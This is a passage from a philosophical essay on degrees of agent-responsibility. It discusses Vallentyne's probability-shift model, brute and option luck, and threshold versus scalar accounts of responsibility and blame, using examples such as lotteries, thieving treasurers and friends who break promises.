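| Pc − Pa | the effect of her particular choice | hers if she foresaw it, otherwise brute luck |
| Ps − Pc | how things turned out after the choice | partly hers, partly brute luck |

"Brute luck" here means whatever an agent is not agent-responsible for. Vallentyne counts the whole of Pi as brute luck only because he considers agents making their first autonomous choice. Pa − Pi is also brute luck, because an agent does not avoid a seizure by lending money or by keeping it.

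### A loan with a certain return

Suppose a woman can lend her money and have $2 tomorrow, or keep it and have $1. She knows this, and nothing can go wrong with the loan. She is 90% disposed to lend and certain to choose autonomously, so Pi and Pa are the same.

| | Chance of $2 | Chance of $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before she chooses | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Change if she lends | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Change if she refuses | −0.9 | +0.9 |

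If she lends, she is responsible for a shift of 0.1 toward having $2, and the other 0.9 is brute luck. If she refuses, she is responsible for a shift of 0.9 toward having $1. So the same person in the same situation is nine times as responsible for the surprising choice as for the expected one.

If there is also a 10% chance that she has a seizure, which would leave her with $1, her initial chance of having $2 falls to 0.81. If she doesn't have the seizure and lends, the chance rises by 0.09 because she chose autonomously and by another 0.1 because she chose to lend. She is still responsible only for the 0.1.

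If two people start in her original situation and only one lends, they end up $1 apart. The lender's shift toward $2 is +0.1 and the refuser's is −0.9, a difference of 1, so under the model, the whole $1 gap is due to their choices. The model differs from more familiar views only when chance also affects what follows a choice.

### Why start from the agent's own disposition?

Vallentyne rejects comparing what an agent did with what would have happened if she had made no choice, because that baseline ignores differences in people's ability to choose well. The comparison may seem more natural than his, and Mario Rizzo and Frank Arnold used it in 1980 to divide liability between people who cause a harm. Suppose two people spend their savings on the same day, and one of them has a congenital disorder that makes it hard for her to put off any pleasure. If she was 95% disposed to spend the money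 and the other person 50%, their shifts are 0.05 and 0.5, but the no-choice baseline would make them equally responsible.

*Brute Luck, Option Luck, and Equality of Initial Opportunities* (2002) treats a person's dispositions to make better or worse choices as part of what she starts life with. Suppose two people each have a 20% chance of receiving 100 units of advantage and an 80% chance of choosing between 200 units and nothing. If she has a 10% disposition to choose nothing and he has a 20% disposition to do so, her opportunities are worth 164 units on average and his are worth only 148, although they have the same options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* gives this approach some independent support, noting that even a person's effort may be inseparable from her level of talent.

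A person's disposition is much harder to find out. The economist John Roemer instead looks at how often people with the same unchosen characteristics make a given choice. We can count such choices but cannot observe a single person's 90% tendency to lend. Vallentyne replies that these frequencies can misrepresent the dispositions behind them, especially in small groups. He also allows the chances to be vague intervals, but concedes that his framework is a "non-starter" if choices have no objective probabilities at all.

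### The lottery ticket

A woman with $1 can keep it or buy a lottery ticket that has a 1% chance of paying $200. She knows the odds and is 90% disposed to buy. She buys the ticket and wins. Before she chose, her chance of ending up with $200 was 0.9%, or 90% of 1%. Buying the ticket raised it to 1%, and the draw raised it to 100%.

The 99 percentage points that came from the draw are hard to classify. Vallentyne thinks it implausible to assign them all to her choice or all to brute luck, because both exposed her to the draw. He divides them in proportion to what each contributed to the 1% chance. Her initial situation contributed nine-tenths of that chance, and her choice contributed one-tenth.

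| Source of the chance of $200 | Percentage points | Brute luck | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial situation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Buying the ticket | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| The draw | 99 | 89.1 | 9.9 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 10 |

On Vallentyne's view, the lottery winner is therefore responsible for only a tenth of her win. He acknowledges in his paper's abstract that this conclusion is "generally rejected". Most people would say that she knowingly took the gamble and is responsible for the whole result.

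### Ninety dollars for the loser

Vallentyne built the model mainly for *brute luck egalitarianism*, a theory of justice under which we should equalise the advantages people get from brute luck but not those they get from their choices. Ronald Dworkin introduced the distinction between brute luck and option luck in 1981. *Option luck*, in his words, is "how deliberate and calculated gambles turn out", as when someone buys a share and its price rises. Being hit by a falling meteorite is an example of brute luck.

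This distinction is hard to apply if every outcome has to be entirely option luck or entirely brute luck. In an example Vallentyne gave in 2002, two travellers in a storm can stop or go on, and they know their choice won't affect their chance of being struck by lightning. Both stop, and lightning strikes one of them. Although they foresaw the risk and made a choice, the result is surely brute luck. Suppose instead that one option had offered a 50% chance of a prize and the other a 50.00001% chance. It would be strange if that tiny difference turned the whole result into option luck. Vallentyne wanted a way to divide outcomes by degree, and although he doubted at the time that a plausible one existed, six years later he proposed the division of the lottery prize.

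Suppose two people with the same 90% disposition buy tickets and only one of them wins. Their starting points were equal, so an egalitarian needs to compare only how the draw affected each of them.

1. The draw raised the winner's chance of $200 by 0.99. Nine-tenths of that is brute luck, which is worth 0.891 × $200, or $178.20.
2. The draw lowered the loser's chance of $200 by 0.01. Nine-tenths of that is also brute luck, which is worth −0.009 × $200, or −$1.80.
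3. Together they have $176.40 of brute luck from the draw, or $88.20 each if they share it equally.
4. The winner therefore gives the loser $90, keeping $110.

In this example, the payment is always $100 multiplied by the buyers' disposition to buy, so two people who were only 10% disposed to buy would settle for $10. Among losing gamblers, the keenest therefore get the most back. For keen buyers, the new model also cancels nine-tenths of the results of ordinary lotteries, which is hard to reconcile with Vallentyne's 2002 criticism that a different view, equality of luck, always cancels such results.

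Vallentyne defends his model with an example in which two people each choose between a long safe path and a short one with a 0.01% chance of being attacked by thugs. Both are 99% disposed to take the short path, both take it, and thugs attack one of them. On the common view, the difference between them is entirely option luck, but it would have been entirely brute luck if a landslide had blocked the long path. Vallentyne finds it implausible that raising the chance of taking the short path from 99% to 100% should make so much difference. On his model, the share of brute luck would only rise from 99% to 100%.

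The argument works against someone who agrees that only the percentage has changed. But a landslide also removes an option. A walker who is 99% disposed to take the short path because she likes the view can still go the other way, and that seems relevant if she is attacked. Someone who holds the common view can count this as relevant without giving any weight to the change from 99% to 100%. The example supports no more than Vallentyne claims, which is only that his account is not clearly inferior and deserves further consideration.

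Eyal also thinks that gamblers may have a claim to help. In *Egalitarian Justice and Innocent Choice*, he argues that a disadvantage can remain unjust even if the person freely chose to risk it. Relational egalitarians, by contrast, think that justice concerns how people stand toward one another in society, and that being so preoccupied with luck is a mistake.

The $90 transfer follows only if we combine the model with brute luck egalitarianism, which Vallentyne had argued against in 2002. He thought justice requires equal opportunities at the start of life, and that we should compensate for later bad luck only when this makes those opportunities more valuable. Suppose everyone has a 90% chance of 100 units and a 10% chance of nothing, and a compensation scheme would cost so much to run that each person would end up with 10. Vallentyne would not compensate the unlucky in this case. So someone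 can accept that the lottery winner is responsible for a tenth of her prize and still think she should keep it all.

### Threats and offers

An armed robber demands a man's wallet. If the man panics so badly that he can't choose autonomously, he has no responsibility for losing it. But suppose he stays calm, and the threat to kill him makes it 99% likely that he will comply. If he hands the wallet over, he is responsible only for the shift in probability from 0.99 to 1, which is 0.01. If the robber had merely threatened to slap him, he might have been 30% likely to comply, and handing the wallet over would be a shift of 0.7.

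Vallentyne counts the effect of the threat on the man's disposition as brute luck and measures the man's responsibility from his new disposition. Threats therefore usually reduce responsibility without removing it. The robber still owes just as much, since he wronged his victim in both cases. On this view, people are also responsible for resisting threats. If the man refuses to hand over his wallet at gunpoint, he is responsible for a shift of 0.99 toward keeping it, whether his refusal was brave or foolish.

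Vallentyne treats offers the same way as threats, but the results are less attractive. Suppose that a bribe is so large that it makes a judge 99% likely to convict an innocent man, and she convicts him. Her choice shifts the chance of a conviction by 0.01, as it would if a death threat had made her 99% likely to convict. Most people would excuse a judge who gave in to such a threat much more readily than one who took the money. Vallentyne can say that the two judges differ in what they were permitted to do and what they owe, because agent-responsibility does not settle either question. But then it is hard to believe that the small shift excuses the threatened judge, since it does not excuse the bribed one.

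### Two bombs and a firing squad

Braham and van Hees (2009) object in *Degrees of Causation* that a choice can raise the chance of an outcome without causing it. Their example comes from the philosopher David Lewis. Two planes each carry a bomb, and neither bomb is certain to explode. One does, and a newspaper runs the headline "Airline Bomb Disaster". The other bomb also raised the chance of that headline but did not cause it.

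If different people planted the bombs, the model seems to imply that the planter of the dud is partly responsible for the headline. Vallentyne's partial answer is that some of what happens after a choice may be unrelated to it, and so counts as brute luck. The explosion on the other plane looks like a good candidate. But to classify it that way, we have to know which bomb led to the headline, and we cannot learn that from the probabilities alone. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (2021) avoids the difficulty by treating causing an outcome and raising its chance as separate grounds for responsibility. On that view, both planters raised the risk, but only one also caused the headline.

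Braham and van Hees add that Vallentyne assumes, without showing, that causal contributions come in degrees. If they do, there are several ways to measure them. In the example of the people with the nails, each nail was enough to guarantee a flat, so their contributions are equal on a measure of how close a cause comes to being sufficient. A measure of the difference each cause makes would instead support Vallentyne's verdict. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, see no clear way to choose between such measures. They argue that we do not need degrees of causation, because we can appeal directly to whatever does come in degrees, such as probability or the amount of harm. Vallentyne could accept this advice with little change to his view. He would describe the shift as a measure of how far the agent is responsible, rather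 than as a partial causal contribution, and leave open whether causation comes in degrees.

Another difficulty arises because Pi includes the dispositions of other people. If a squad of soldiers is ordered to shoot an innocent prisoner, each soldier can argue that the others will almost certainly fire, so his own shot hardly changes the prisoner's chance of dying. Hiller and Heitzig (2021), in *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, adapt Vallentyne's idea to decisions about climate change, where every large polluter can make the same argument. They consider every combination of things the others might do, and generally refuse to assign probabilities to other people's actions because such probabilities would let agents evade responsibility they ought to bear. On this approach, a soldier who fires is fully responsible, because for all he knows his shot might be the one that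 matters.

Their solution gives the right result for the soldiers, but it leaves out information that often seems relevant. If a colleague has locked the office every night for ten years, someone who leaves without checking the door takes a smaller risk than if the colleague were forgetful. Vallentyne's model reflects that difference.

### If earlier events settle every choice

If the past and the laws of nature had already settled that the woman would make the loan, her choice would change nothing. This is true of every choice in a deterministic world, so Vallentyne accepts that nobody in such a world is agent-responsible for anything. Nor would a computer program be, if each of its steps followed from the one before.

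*The Metaphysical Case for Luck Egalitarianism* argues that if determinism is true and rules out responsibility, brute luck egalitarians, who want to compensate people for bad luck, have to compensate them for every disadvantage, so their theory recommends the same thing as plain equality. If earlier events had settled that both gamblers would buy tickets, for example, the winner would owe the loser $100, and each would end up with half the prize. The paper presents this dependence on determinism as an advantage, because a theory that refers only to responsibility can follow whichever account of free will turns out to be correct. It proposes that governments act on an educated guess, perhaps made by a committee of specialists, because they cannot wait for philosophers to agree.

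Vallentyne's model lacks this flexibility because its measure of responsibility already relies on one position in the debate about free will. Compatibilists would need a different causal test, such as Fischer and Ravizza's, which depends on what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently under certain hypothetical conditions. Vallentyne is "deeply suspicious" of such tests because he thinks responsibility depends on the actual circumstances. He says he assumes this without defending it, so he gives compatibilists no reason to change their minds.

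The opposite worry is that undetermined choices are merely random. Imagine two lenders who are alike in every respect until the moment of choice, including their 90% disposition to lend. One lends and the other doesn't. Nothing about their beliefs, desires or characters explains the difference, yet on the model it is entirely due to their choices. Vallentyne himself argued that if two people throw rocks at a window, a gust of wind should not affect how much we blame them. A critic can ask why the difference between the lenders reflects their agency any better than a gust of wind would.

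Vallentyne gives the standard reply that an autonomous choice is not random, because the agent makes it deliberately and for reasons. This explains why each lender's choice is her own. The refuser, for example, may have thought that a dollar in the hand was worth more than two tomorrow. But the reply does not explain why she acted on that thought when her double did not. Vallentyne adds that he has nothing new to say about the problem, which remains in dispute. In *Have Compatibilists Solved the Luck Problem for Libertarians?* (2014), Kearns and Mele examine two answers that compatibilists had offered on behalf of people who believe in undetermined free choices, and conclude that neither gives them what they need.

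### Honest Rosa and thieving Victor

The model's most surprising implication is that people can bear little responsibility for doing what they were always likely to do. Suppose that Rosa and Victor are the treasurers of two clubs, and each finds $1,000 that nobody else knows about. Rosa is 99% disposed to bank it for the club, Victor is 99% disposed to pocket it, and both act as they are disposed to. If these are their first choices, each is responsible for a shift of only 0.01, so Rosa gets hardly any credit for her honesty and Victor bears hardly any responsibility for his theft. If Rosa had pocketed the money, she would have been responsible for a shift of 0.99 toward theft, 99 times as much as Victor.

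One of Vallentyne's three replies to the charge that his model leaves too little room for responsibility is that people who act against a strong disposition are highly responsible for what they do. This is true, but it is the source of the problem, and it doesn't help Rosa or count against Victor.

He also says that people usually have many options and may not be strongly disposed toward any of them. If someone has ten options and a 10% chance of choosing each, any choice she makes involves a shift of 0.9. That helps only if the options lead to different outcomes. Suppose a man has ten equally likely options, nine of which are different ways of killing his uncle, while the tenth is to leave him alone. He chooses poison. He is responsible for a shift of 0.9 toward *poisoning* his uncle, but only 0.1 toward his uncle's death, because he was already 90% likely to kill him somehow.

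The third answer, which Vallentyne considers the most important, is that responsibility builds up over a series of choices. In his example, a woman chooses between a big button and a small one every second for 32 seconds. She gets $1,000 if she presses the big button all 32 times, but if she presses the small one, the choices end and she gets $1. She is 90% disposed to press the big button each time, and she always does.

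Her initial chance of winning $1,000 is 0.9 to the power of 32, which is about 3.4% (Vallentyne gives roughly 4%). Her choices raise it to 100%, an increase of more than 96 percentage points, or about three per press on average. The increases grow with each press, from less than half a percentage point for the first (3.4% to 3.8%) to ten for the last (90% to 100%). She is responsible for nearly all of her success even though she did the likely thing at every step.

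The example shows that small shifts can add up to a large one. But it works because someone with a 90% disposition will probably slip at least once in 32 attempts. The result changes if the disposition is stronger.

| Disposition to press the big button each time | Initial chance of $1,000 | Shift due to all 32 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.4% | 96.6 points |
| 99% | 72.5% | 27.5 points |
| 99.9% | 96.8% | 3.2 points |

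A woman with a 99.9% disposition would need to press the button about 3,370 times to be as responsible for winning as the woman in Vallentyne's example. So the appeal to past choices works for fairly reliable people, but much less well for extremely reliable ones.

Past choices can also help by shaping a person's later dispositions, which the button example leaves out. If Rosa used to be tempted by money and made herself honest through years of small decisions, her 99% disposition is partly her own work. Vallentyne says that people are often partly responsible for the baseline from which we measure their later choices. This is his best answer, because it gives Rosa credit for her character as well as for her decision to bank the money. It also fits Mele's suggestion that a child's first responsible actions carry only a little responsibility.

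Under this model, however, someone who was honest from the start gets almost no credit. If Rosa never felt any temptation, her disposition came from her genes and her parents, so her honesty counts as almost entirely brute luck. In 2002, Vallentyne described a woman who freely chooses an education and a wonderful life over drug addiction and a terrible one. He thought it "intuitively strange" to call her wonderful life brute luck just because it was the only reasonable option. Yet if this was her first choice and she was 90% disposed to make it, her wonderful life is 90% brute luck under his later model.

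Vallentyne can condemn Victor on other grounds. Victor's character may be vicious even if he is not responsible for having it, and in the narrow sense he is responsible for deciding to do something he believed would harm the club. These judgments are compatible with the model, but they do not make him any more responsible for the missing money.

Hiller and Heitzig avoid the problem by measuring responsibility against the agent's best available strategy rather than her disposition. For each choice she makes, they measure how far it raises the risk of harm above the lowest level she could have secured, and they add up the results. Suppose a man sees a stranger drowning but finishes his ice cream before helping, when there is a 30% chance that the stranger will drown in the meantime. He is responsible to degree 0.3 for taking that risk, even if he then reaches the stranger in time. His disposition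 to dawdle makes no difference. By this measure, Victor is fully responsible for the theft, because he could have eliminated the risk by banking the money.

This is the more natural verdict on Victor, but the measure covers only undesirable outcomes, so Rosa gets no credit. It also does not account for the kind of bad luck that Vallentyne wanted to recognise. If Victor had been born with a disorder that made it extremely hard to resist taking money, his best available strategy would still have been to bank it, so under this measure he would be just as responsible as a thief who could easily have resisted.

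## Does responsibility come in degrees, or only blame?

Suppose one thief has a disorder that makes stealing almost irresistible, while another could easily have walked away. Some people would call the first thief less responsible. Others would say that both are equally responsible, since each took the money and knew what he was doing, but that the first is less to blame. The dispute matters for agent-responsibility because Vallentyne defines it with the words "to the extent that", which suggests that it comes in degrees. He considers Fischer and Ravizza's theory the most sophisticated account of responsibility, but notes that they do not deal systematically with partial responsibility.

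At least three things about a wrongdoer can come in degrees. Take Victor, the treasurer who pocketed $1,000 of his club's money. He might have *contributed* less to the theft because another member helped him hide the cash. A disorder might have made him less *capable* of choosing well. Or he might have *known* less, if he thought the money probably belonged to the club but was not sure. These can vary independently, since a clear-headed, well-informed person may play a small part in a crime, and a very disturbed one may commit it alone.

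Vallentyne measures contribution by shifts in probability, and his rule about false beliefs covers part of what knowledge adds. But in his model, an agent's choice is either autonomous or not, with no degrees in between.

### One threshold, many degrees of blame

Honoré holds that "there are no degrees of responsibility", only degrees of the capacity to control one's behaviour. English law allows a killer with an abnormality of mind to plead "diminished responsibility", which reduces murder to manslaughter. Honoré treats that phrase as shorthand for being responsible but not wholly to blame. Scottish courts reached a similar compromise much earlier. In 1867 a judge invited a jury to convict a man of culpable homicide instead of murder because, although he was not insane, his state of mind was an extenuating circumstance.

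Honoré uses "capacity" to mean a general ability. A man who can usually jump a six-foot ditch still has that ability on the day he falls in. So the claim that an offender could have acted differently is about what she can generally do, not about whether she could have resisted those particular impulses at that moment.

Honoré finds it "remarkably difficult" to explain why a lower capacity should reduce blame. His best suggestion is an analogy with a horse race, where it would be unfair to add weight to the horse already carrying the most. The analogy suits punishment, which sets people back, better than it suits a friend's private judgment that someone was not entirely to blame.

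According to *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson 2012), Fischer and Ravizza also treat moral responsibility as a threshold and only blameworthiness as a matter of degree. Similarly, citizens must reach a certain age to have the right to vote, but a sixty-year-old has no more of a right than a twenty-year-old. Anyone above the threshold for responsibility is open to praise and blame, and other facts determine how much she deserves. But two people on either side of the threshold may be almost equally capable. Defenders of a threshold can reply that it is vague, like the line between childhood and adulthood.

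### Two friends who never came

Coates and Swenson argue that a full theory must also explain how one person can be more responsible than another. They imagine two friends who each promise to collect you from the airport and fail to come. Marcia had depression and had trouble getting off the couch. Thomas was watching a film he had already seen many times and didn't feel like leaving. Coates and Swenson think both are responsible, but that Thomas is more responsible and therefore more to blame.

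They build on Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism behind an action be *receptive*, recognising reasons in an intelligible pattern, and *reactive*, so that the agent acts on those reasons. The standard for reactivity is low, since the same mechanism need only respond to a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation. Marcia meets it because, even while depressed, she would have left her apartment if it had caught fire or if a credible caller had offered her a million dollars to go out.

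Coates and Swenson compare the two friends by asking how different things would have had to be for each to act on a sufficient reason. A possible world is a complete way things might have been, and it is *near* if it differs from the actual world only in minor respects. A duller film might have been enough to get Thomas to the airport, while Marcia would have needed a fire or a large sum of money, so Thomas was more reactive.

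People can also differ in responsibility because they differ in receptivity. Alexandra, who is fourteen, and Davis, who is thirty-seven, have each robbed a convenience store. Both would have stayed out if they had known about the security cameras, so they seem about equally reactive. But a fourteen-year-old usually appreciates moral reasons less fully and applies them less consistently than an adult, which makes Alexandra less responsible.

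A critic might object that this excuses racists, who often fail to recognise that other people have an equal claim to respect. Coates and Swenson reply that a man who has dulled his own sensitivity by choosing to think hateful thoughts for years is not substantially less responsible. They accept that insensitivity with another cause does reduce responsibility. They think a racist in the American South before the Civil War was less responsible than a racist today, though still to blame.

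The measure of nearness has a more serious problem. Suppose that Thomas is so selfish that only a fire would get him off the couch. The nearest world in which he leaves is now as distant as Marcia's, so his selfishness reduces his responsibility as much as her illness reduces hers. Alex Kaiserman, a philosopher who has written widely on degrees of responsibility, suggests a repair that compares two distances:

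1. the distance to the nearest world in which the agent *chooses* to act otherwise
2. the distance to the nearest world in which she chooses to act otherwise *and does*.

Dividing the first distance by the second gives a number between zero and one. Suppose the selfish Thomas would choose to leave only in a world eight steps away, but would then leave without difficulty. His score is 8/8, or 1. Marcia might choose to leave in a world two steps away but manage it only in a world eight steps away, so her score is 2/8, or 0.25. If her depression prevents her from making the choice, we need a second fraction, which compares worlds in which she wants to choose differently with worlds in which she succeeds. The repair separates unwillingness from inability, but nobody can measure the distances between possible worlds.

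### Effort, sacrifice and motive

Marcia seems less to blame because keeping her promise was harder for her. In *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, Nelkin (2016) argues that praise and blame depend partly on how difficult an action is and how much sacrifice it requires. The two can vary separately. A weak swimmer who rescues a child from a pond makes a great effort, while a strong swimmer may do it easily but ruin an expensive watch. Nelkin thinks that even a fine-grained measure of responsiveness to reasons, such as the one Coates and Swenson propose, does not capture difficulty, so the theory needs another dimension.

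But difficulty does not always excuse. A man may find it extremely hard to be civil to his new neighbours because he despises foreigners, and that difficulty makes his rudeness no better. Hartford, in *Difficulty & quality of will*, argues that difficulty reduces blame only through its bearing on the quality of a person's will. Marcia's struggle shows that she may have cared about her promise, but the rude man's shows only how much he despises foreigners.

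Hannah Tierney argues that accounts based on difficulty are also incomplete because responsibility depends partly on the quality of the reasons for which people act. Suppose that a third friend could have left home as easily as Thomas but stayed to comfort her brother after a bad day. Tierney's approach can treat her as less responsible for breaking her promise than Thomas is for breaking his. Defenders of a threshold would say that she is equally responsible but deserves less blame, because her better reason made what she did less wrong. Their explanation is at least as natural in this case.

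### What they could have done, and what moved them

The legal philosopher Michael Moore agrees that responsibility comes in degrees, but he measures it by the agent's ability to do otherwise. In his view, a person could have chosen otherwise if she would have done so given a strong enough desire to, and could have acted otherwise if she would have done so given a firm enough intention. The stronger the desire or the firmer the intention she would have needed, the less able she was to do otherwise, and the less responsible she is.

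Kaiserman objects with a variation on Frankfurt's story of Black and Jones. Applied to Thomas, the variation is that a neuroscientist monitors his brain and will keep him on the couch if he develops a strong desire to leave. He never does, so she does nothing. No desire, however strong, would have led Thomas to choose differently, so Moore's test implies that he is not responsible, even though the neuroscientist had nothing to do with why he stayed.

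Moore can answer that we should hold Thomas's own brain fixed and ignore outsiders who might tamper with it. Kaiserman then places the obstacle inside Thomas. Suppose Thomas has a dormant compulsive disorder that would have taken over if he had strongly wanted to leave, but that played no part in his actual decision. He still seems fully responsible. Coates and Swenson face the same problem, and they solve it by disregarding anything causally isolated from the action when they judge how similar two worlds are. This gives the right verdict on Thomas but concedes a great deal to Kaiserman, because we must now establish what actually caused the action before we can apply the measure.

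On Kaiserman's own account, a person is responsible for an action to the extent that it was caused by reasons to do it and by the absence of reasons against it. For example, Alan and Betty each eat a slice of cake because they want it. Alan would not have eaten it if it had been poisoned, but Betty, who has a pathological relationship with food, would have eaten it anyway. So the absence of poison helped cause Alan to eat the cake, but not Betty, and she is therefore less responsible. If reasons and the absence of opposing reasons contributed 40% to Marcia's staying at home, and depression contributed the other 60%, she would be 40% responsible for it.

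The two philosophers also disagree about good conduct. Suppose a small child resists one marshmallow to get two later, which is what she most wants. On Moore's account, she is fully responsible for her restraint. Kaiserman would give her only partial credit if she succeeded partly because of the time of day and the lack of distractions.

Another of Kaiserman's objections is especially relevant to a notion of responsibility without moral content. Moore's test is whether the agent would have acted otherwise if her intention had been as firm as *morality* requires of someone like her. To apply it to an addict who resolves to give up drugs and then relapses, we would have to know how wrong it is to take drugs. Kaiserman thinks we should be able to tell whether the addict is responsible for taking them without knowing that.

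### Can one cause contribute more than another?

Kaiserman needs percentages such as Marcia's 40%, but he does not claim that causing itself comes in degrees. In his view, causes produce an effect jointly, and each may contribute more or less. Similarly, several people can surround a tree together although none surrounds it alone, and one of them may do more of the surrounding. Baron and colleagues argue against degrees of contribution as well as degrees of causation.

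They oppose the common assumption that how responsible you are for an outcome depends partly on what Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, calls "your precise causal contribution" to it. Sartorio describes three people who each release ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of the first person's liquid pollutes the water, all of the second's evaporates, and all but one drop of the third's evaporates. If causal contribution has no degrees, it may seem that the first and third people must be equally culpable.

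Baron and colleagues reply that the first person caused more *pollution*, so we don't need to call him more of a cause. Defenders of a threshold can welcome this reply. On Zimmerman's compromise about moral luck, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a polluter responsible for ten litres and one responsible for a drop can be responsible to the same degree.

A death is harder to handle, because one person can't cause more of it than another. Baron and colleagues suggest looking for another difference, such as who hit the victim harder or did more of the planning. Likewise, if two bullies would never have started without their ringleader, we can blame him more because he was more *necessary* for the bullying. Baron and colleagues call this "cutting out the middleman".

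When researchers ask how far people agree that one event caused another, participants often choose the middle of the scale. They may be unsure whether something was a cause at all, even though their answers seem to show that ordinary people think of causation as graded. Kevin O'Neill and colleagues found that people gave these middling answers with low confidence and the extreme answers with high confidence.

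Baron and colleagues' strongest argument concerns the many ways to measure a contribution. They imagine a paper with three authors. A had the guiding idea, B worked the most hours and C wrote the most words. Suppose the full rankings are as follows:

| Author | Guiding idea | Hours worked | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

We might try to combine these by asking who comes out ahead on most measures. A beats B on two of the three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so nobody comes first. Baron and colleagues argue that the trouble is general, using a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about combining voters' preferences. When there are at least three things to compare, no rule can do all of the following:

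- produce a complete ranking from any set of individual rankings
- put one thing above another whenever every individual ranking does
- compare two things only by how they stand to each other on each measure
- avoid always copying a single measure.

They conclude that no overall degree of causation could settle how much responsibility each person bears.

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, which do not record *how far* ahead one author is. Someone who could convert ideas, hours and words to a common scale could escape the conclusion, though it is hard to say how many hours a good idea is worth. The argument may also rule out degrees of overall responsibility, which seems to combine contribution, capacity and knowledge in much the same way. Baron and colleagues answer that we do not usually merge legal, moral and other kinds of responsibility. But all three factors bear on moral responsibility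 alone. If one thief contributed more and his accomplice knew more, there may be no fact about which of them was more responsible overall. Scalar theorists can accept this, because other comparisons do have answers. Thomas, for example, was more responsible than Marcia, because he was more capable and neither contributed or knew more than the other.

### Are our feelings too coarse?

Followers of Strawson who hold that people are responsible *because* reactive attitudes toward them are appropriate face a further difficulty with degrees. *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility* (Carty 2025) discusses a challenge from Shawn Wang in which Henry and Heru each steal from Ann, and Heru is very slightly less morally competent. If responsibility comes in fine degrees, Heru is slightly less responsible. But Wang thinks that human emotions are too coarse to vary with such a small difference.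 If so, responsibility comes in finer degrees than appropriate resentment does, and cannot depend entirely on it.

A Strawsonian could deny that responsibility is so finely graded, but Carty instead argues that emotions may be finely graded too. Strawson said that parents cannot treat young children either as fully responsible or with complete detachment, and that their attitudes shift gradually as the children grow. Carty argues that a child becomes partially responsible because she becomes a more appropriate target of these partly suspended attitudes. Carty also cites research on fear, in which tendencies to act vary closely with features of a threat such as its size, speed and distance. Emotions may therefore differ in many small ways that people have no words for.

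This answers the claim that emotions are *always* too coarse, and Carty claims only that they can sometimes be fine enough. It does not help Ann much. A mother's attitude to her son may pass through hundreds of small steps in ten years, but that does not show that she could distinguish two boys who differ by one step. A Strawsonian might add that slightly weaker resentment toward Heru would be appropriate even if Ann could not feel it. Wang could then ask how an emotion that nobody can feel can be the standard for what people are responsible for.

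### Is the disagreement only about a word?

Marcia and Thomas show how little may separate the two sides.

| Question | Threshold view | Coates and Swenson |
|---|---|---|
| Are both responsible for breaking their promises? | yes | yes |
| Was Thomas better able to keep his? | yes | yes |
| Is Thomas more responsible? | no | yes |
| Is Thomas more to blame? | yes | yes |

The two sides disagree only about the third question, and for this pair of cases the dispute is largely verbal. If they talked about ability and blame instead of using the word "responsible", they could agree about everything that matters to the person waiting at the airport.

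It becomes more substantial if both friends keep their promises. Most people would give Marcia more credit than Thomas for coming. Defenders of a threshold can easily explain this by saying that her illness reduces the blame for failing and increases the praise for succeeding, while her responsibility stays the same. Anyone who says that depression makes Marcia less responsible for whatever she does must explain why she deserves more praise for coming if she is less responsible for it. Coates and Swenson's measure of reactivity does not imply that she is less responsible for coming. She counts as highly reactive when she sets out for the airport, because a good reason to stay at home would easily have stopped her. But Thomas is highly reactive too, so the measure gives no reason to praise her more.

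The sides may also disagree when nobody is to blame. Suppose two careful people accidentally damage a neighbour's fence together, and both could have foreseen a small risk. If responsibility has degrees, the more responsible person might fairly pay more. A defender of the threshold cannot divide the cost by blame, because neither person is to blame, and has to use something else, such as how much damage each person did.

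### Degrees without moral content

Much of the argument about capacity carries over to agent-responsibility. The sunbather who cares nothing for morality can be more or less responsive to reasons, depending on how much pain or expense it would take to get her into the shade. Marcia's depression made it harder for her to act on reasons of any kind. Alexandra's immaturity, by contrast, is partly a failure to appreciate *moral* reasons. If she understands money, cameras and prison as well as Davis does and has as much self-control, she may be as agent-responsible for the robbery as he is but less morally responsible.

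This makes Vallentyne's distinction more important than it seemed in the case of children. Perhaps few people are agent-responsible for a harm without being morally responsible for it at all. But if both kinds of responsibility come in degrees, many people may have much more of one than of the other.

Arguments based on the moral quality of a person's will or reasons do not carry over to agent-responsibility. Hartford's rude neighbour and the friend who comforted her brother differ from others in ways that matter for blame, but their choices may be just as autonomous. Moore's test would also need a different standard of firmness, because its current one depends on what morality requires. Kaiserman's account carries over more easily because the version he finds most plausible counts whatever the agent values as a source of reasons. Wang's challenge affects conceptions that define agent-responsibility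 by reactive attitudes, but not the ledger conception, whose entries can be as fine-grained as the facts about choice and chance.

Vallentyne's own measure works surprisingly well for the two friends. If Marcia was 90% disposed to stay at home and Thomas 50%, she is responsible for a shift of 0.1 if she stays and 0.9 if she goes, while he is responsible for a shift of 0.5 either way. A single scale thus gives her less responsibility than Thomas for failing to go and more for going. However, the figures would be the same if Marcia's disposition to stay came from selfishness.

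Baron and colleagues' argument about rankings does not directly refute this measure, because Vallentyne uses only one kind of contribution, the change in probability, and so has no rankings to combine. He would still have to explain why that kind should take priority over the others. If he also treated autonomy as a matter of degree, he would have to combine it with the change in probability. A panicking man whose choice is only half autonomous may make a large difference to the probability that someone dies, while a calm man makes a small one, and the model has no rule for deciding which of them is more responsible for the death.

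## Can responsibility be defined precisely without moral premises?

Vallentyne's probability model is one of several attempts to replace words such as "suitably" with something calculable. Game theorists, logicians and computer scientists have proposed others, often with machines in mind. A definition must spell out every condition before a program can apply it. If it can do so without mentioning what is wrong or owed, that is good evidence that responsibility without moral content is a coherent idea.

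One case tests most of these definitions. Two assassins, Greta and Hugo, fire from different rooftops, and their bullets pierce the victim's heart at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither assassin could have saved him by holding fire. Yet most people would say that each is responsible for his death. In a variant, Greta's bullet kills the victim just before Hugo's arrives.

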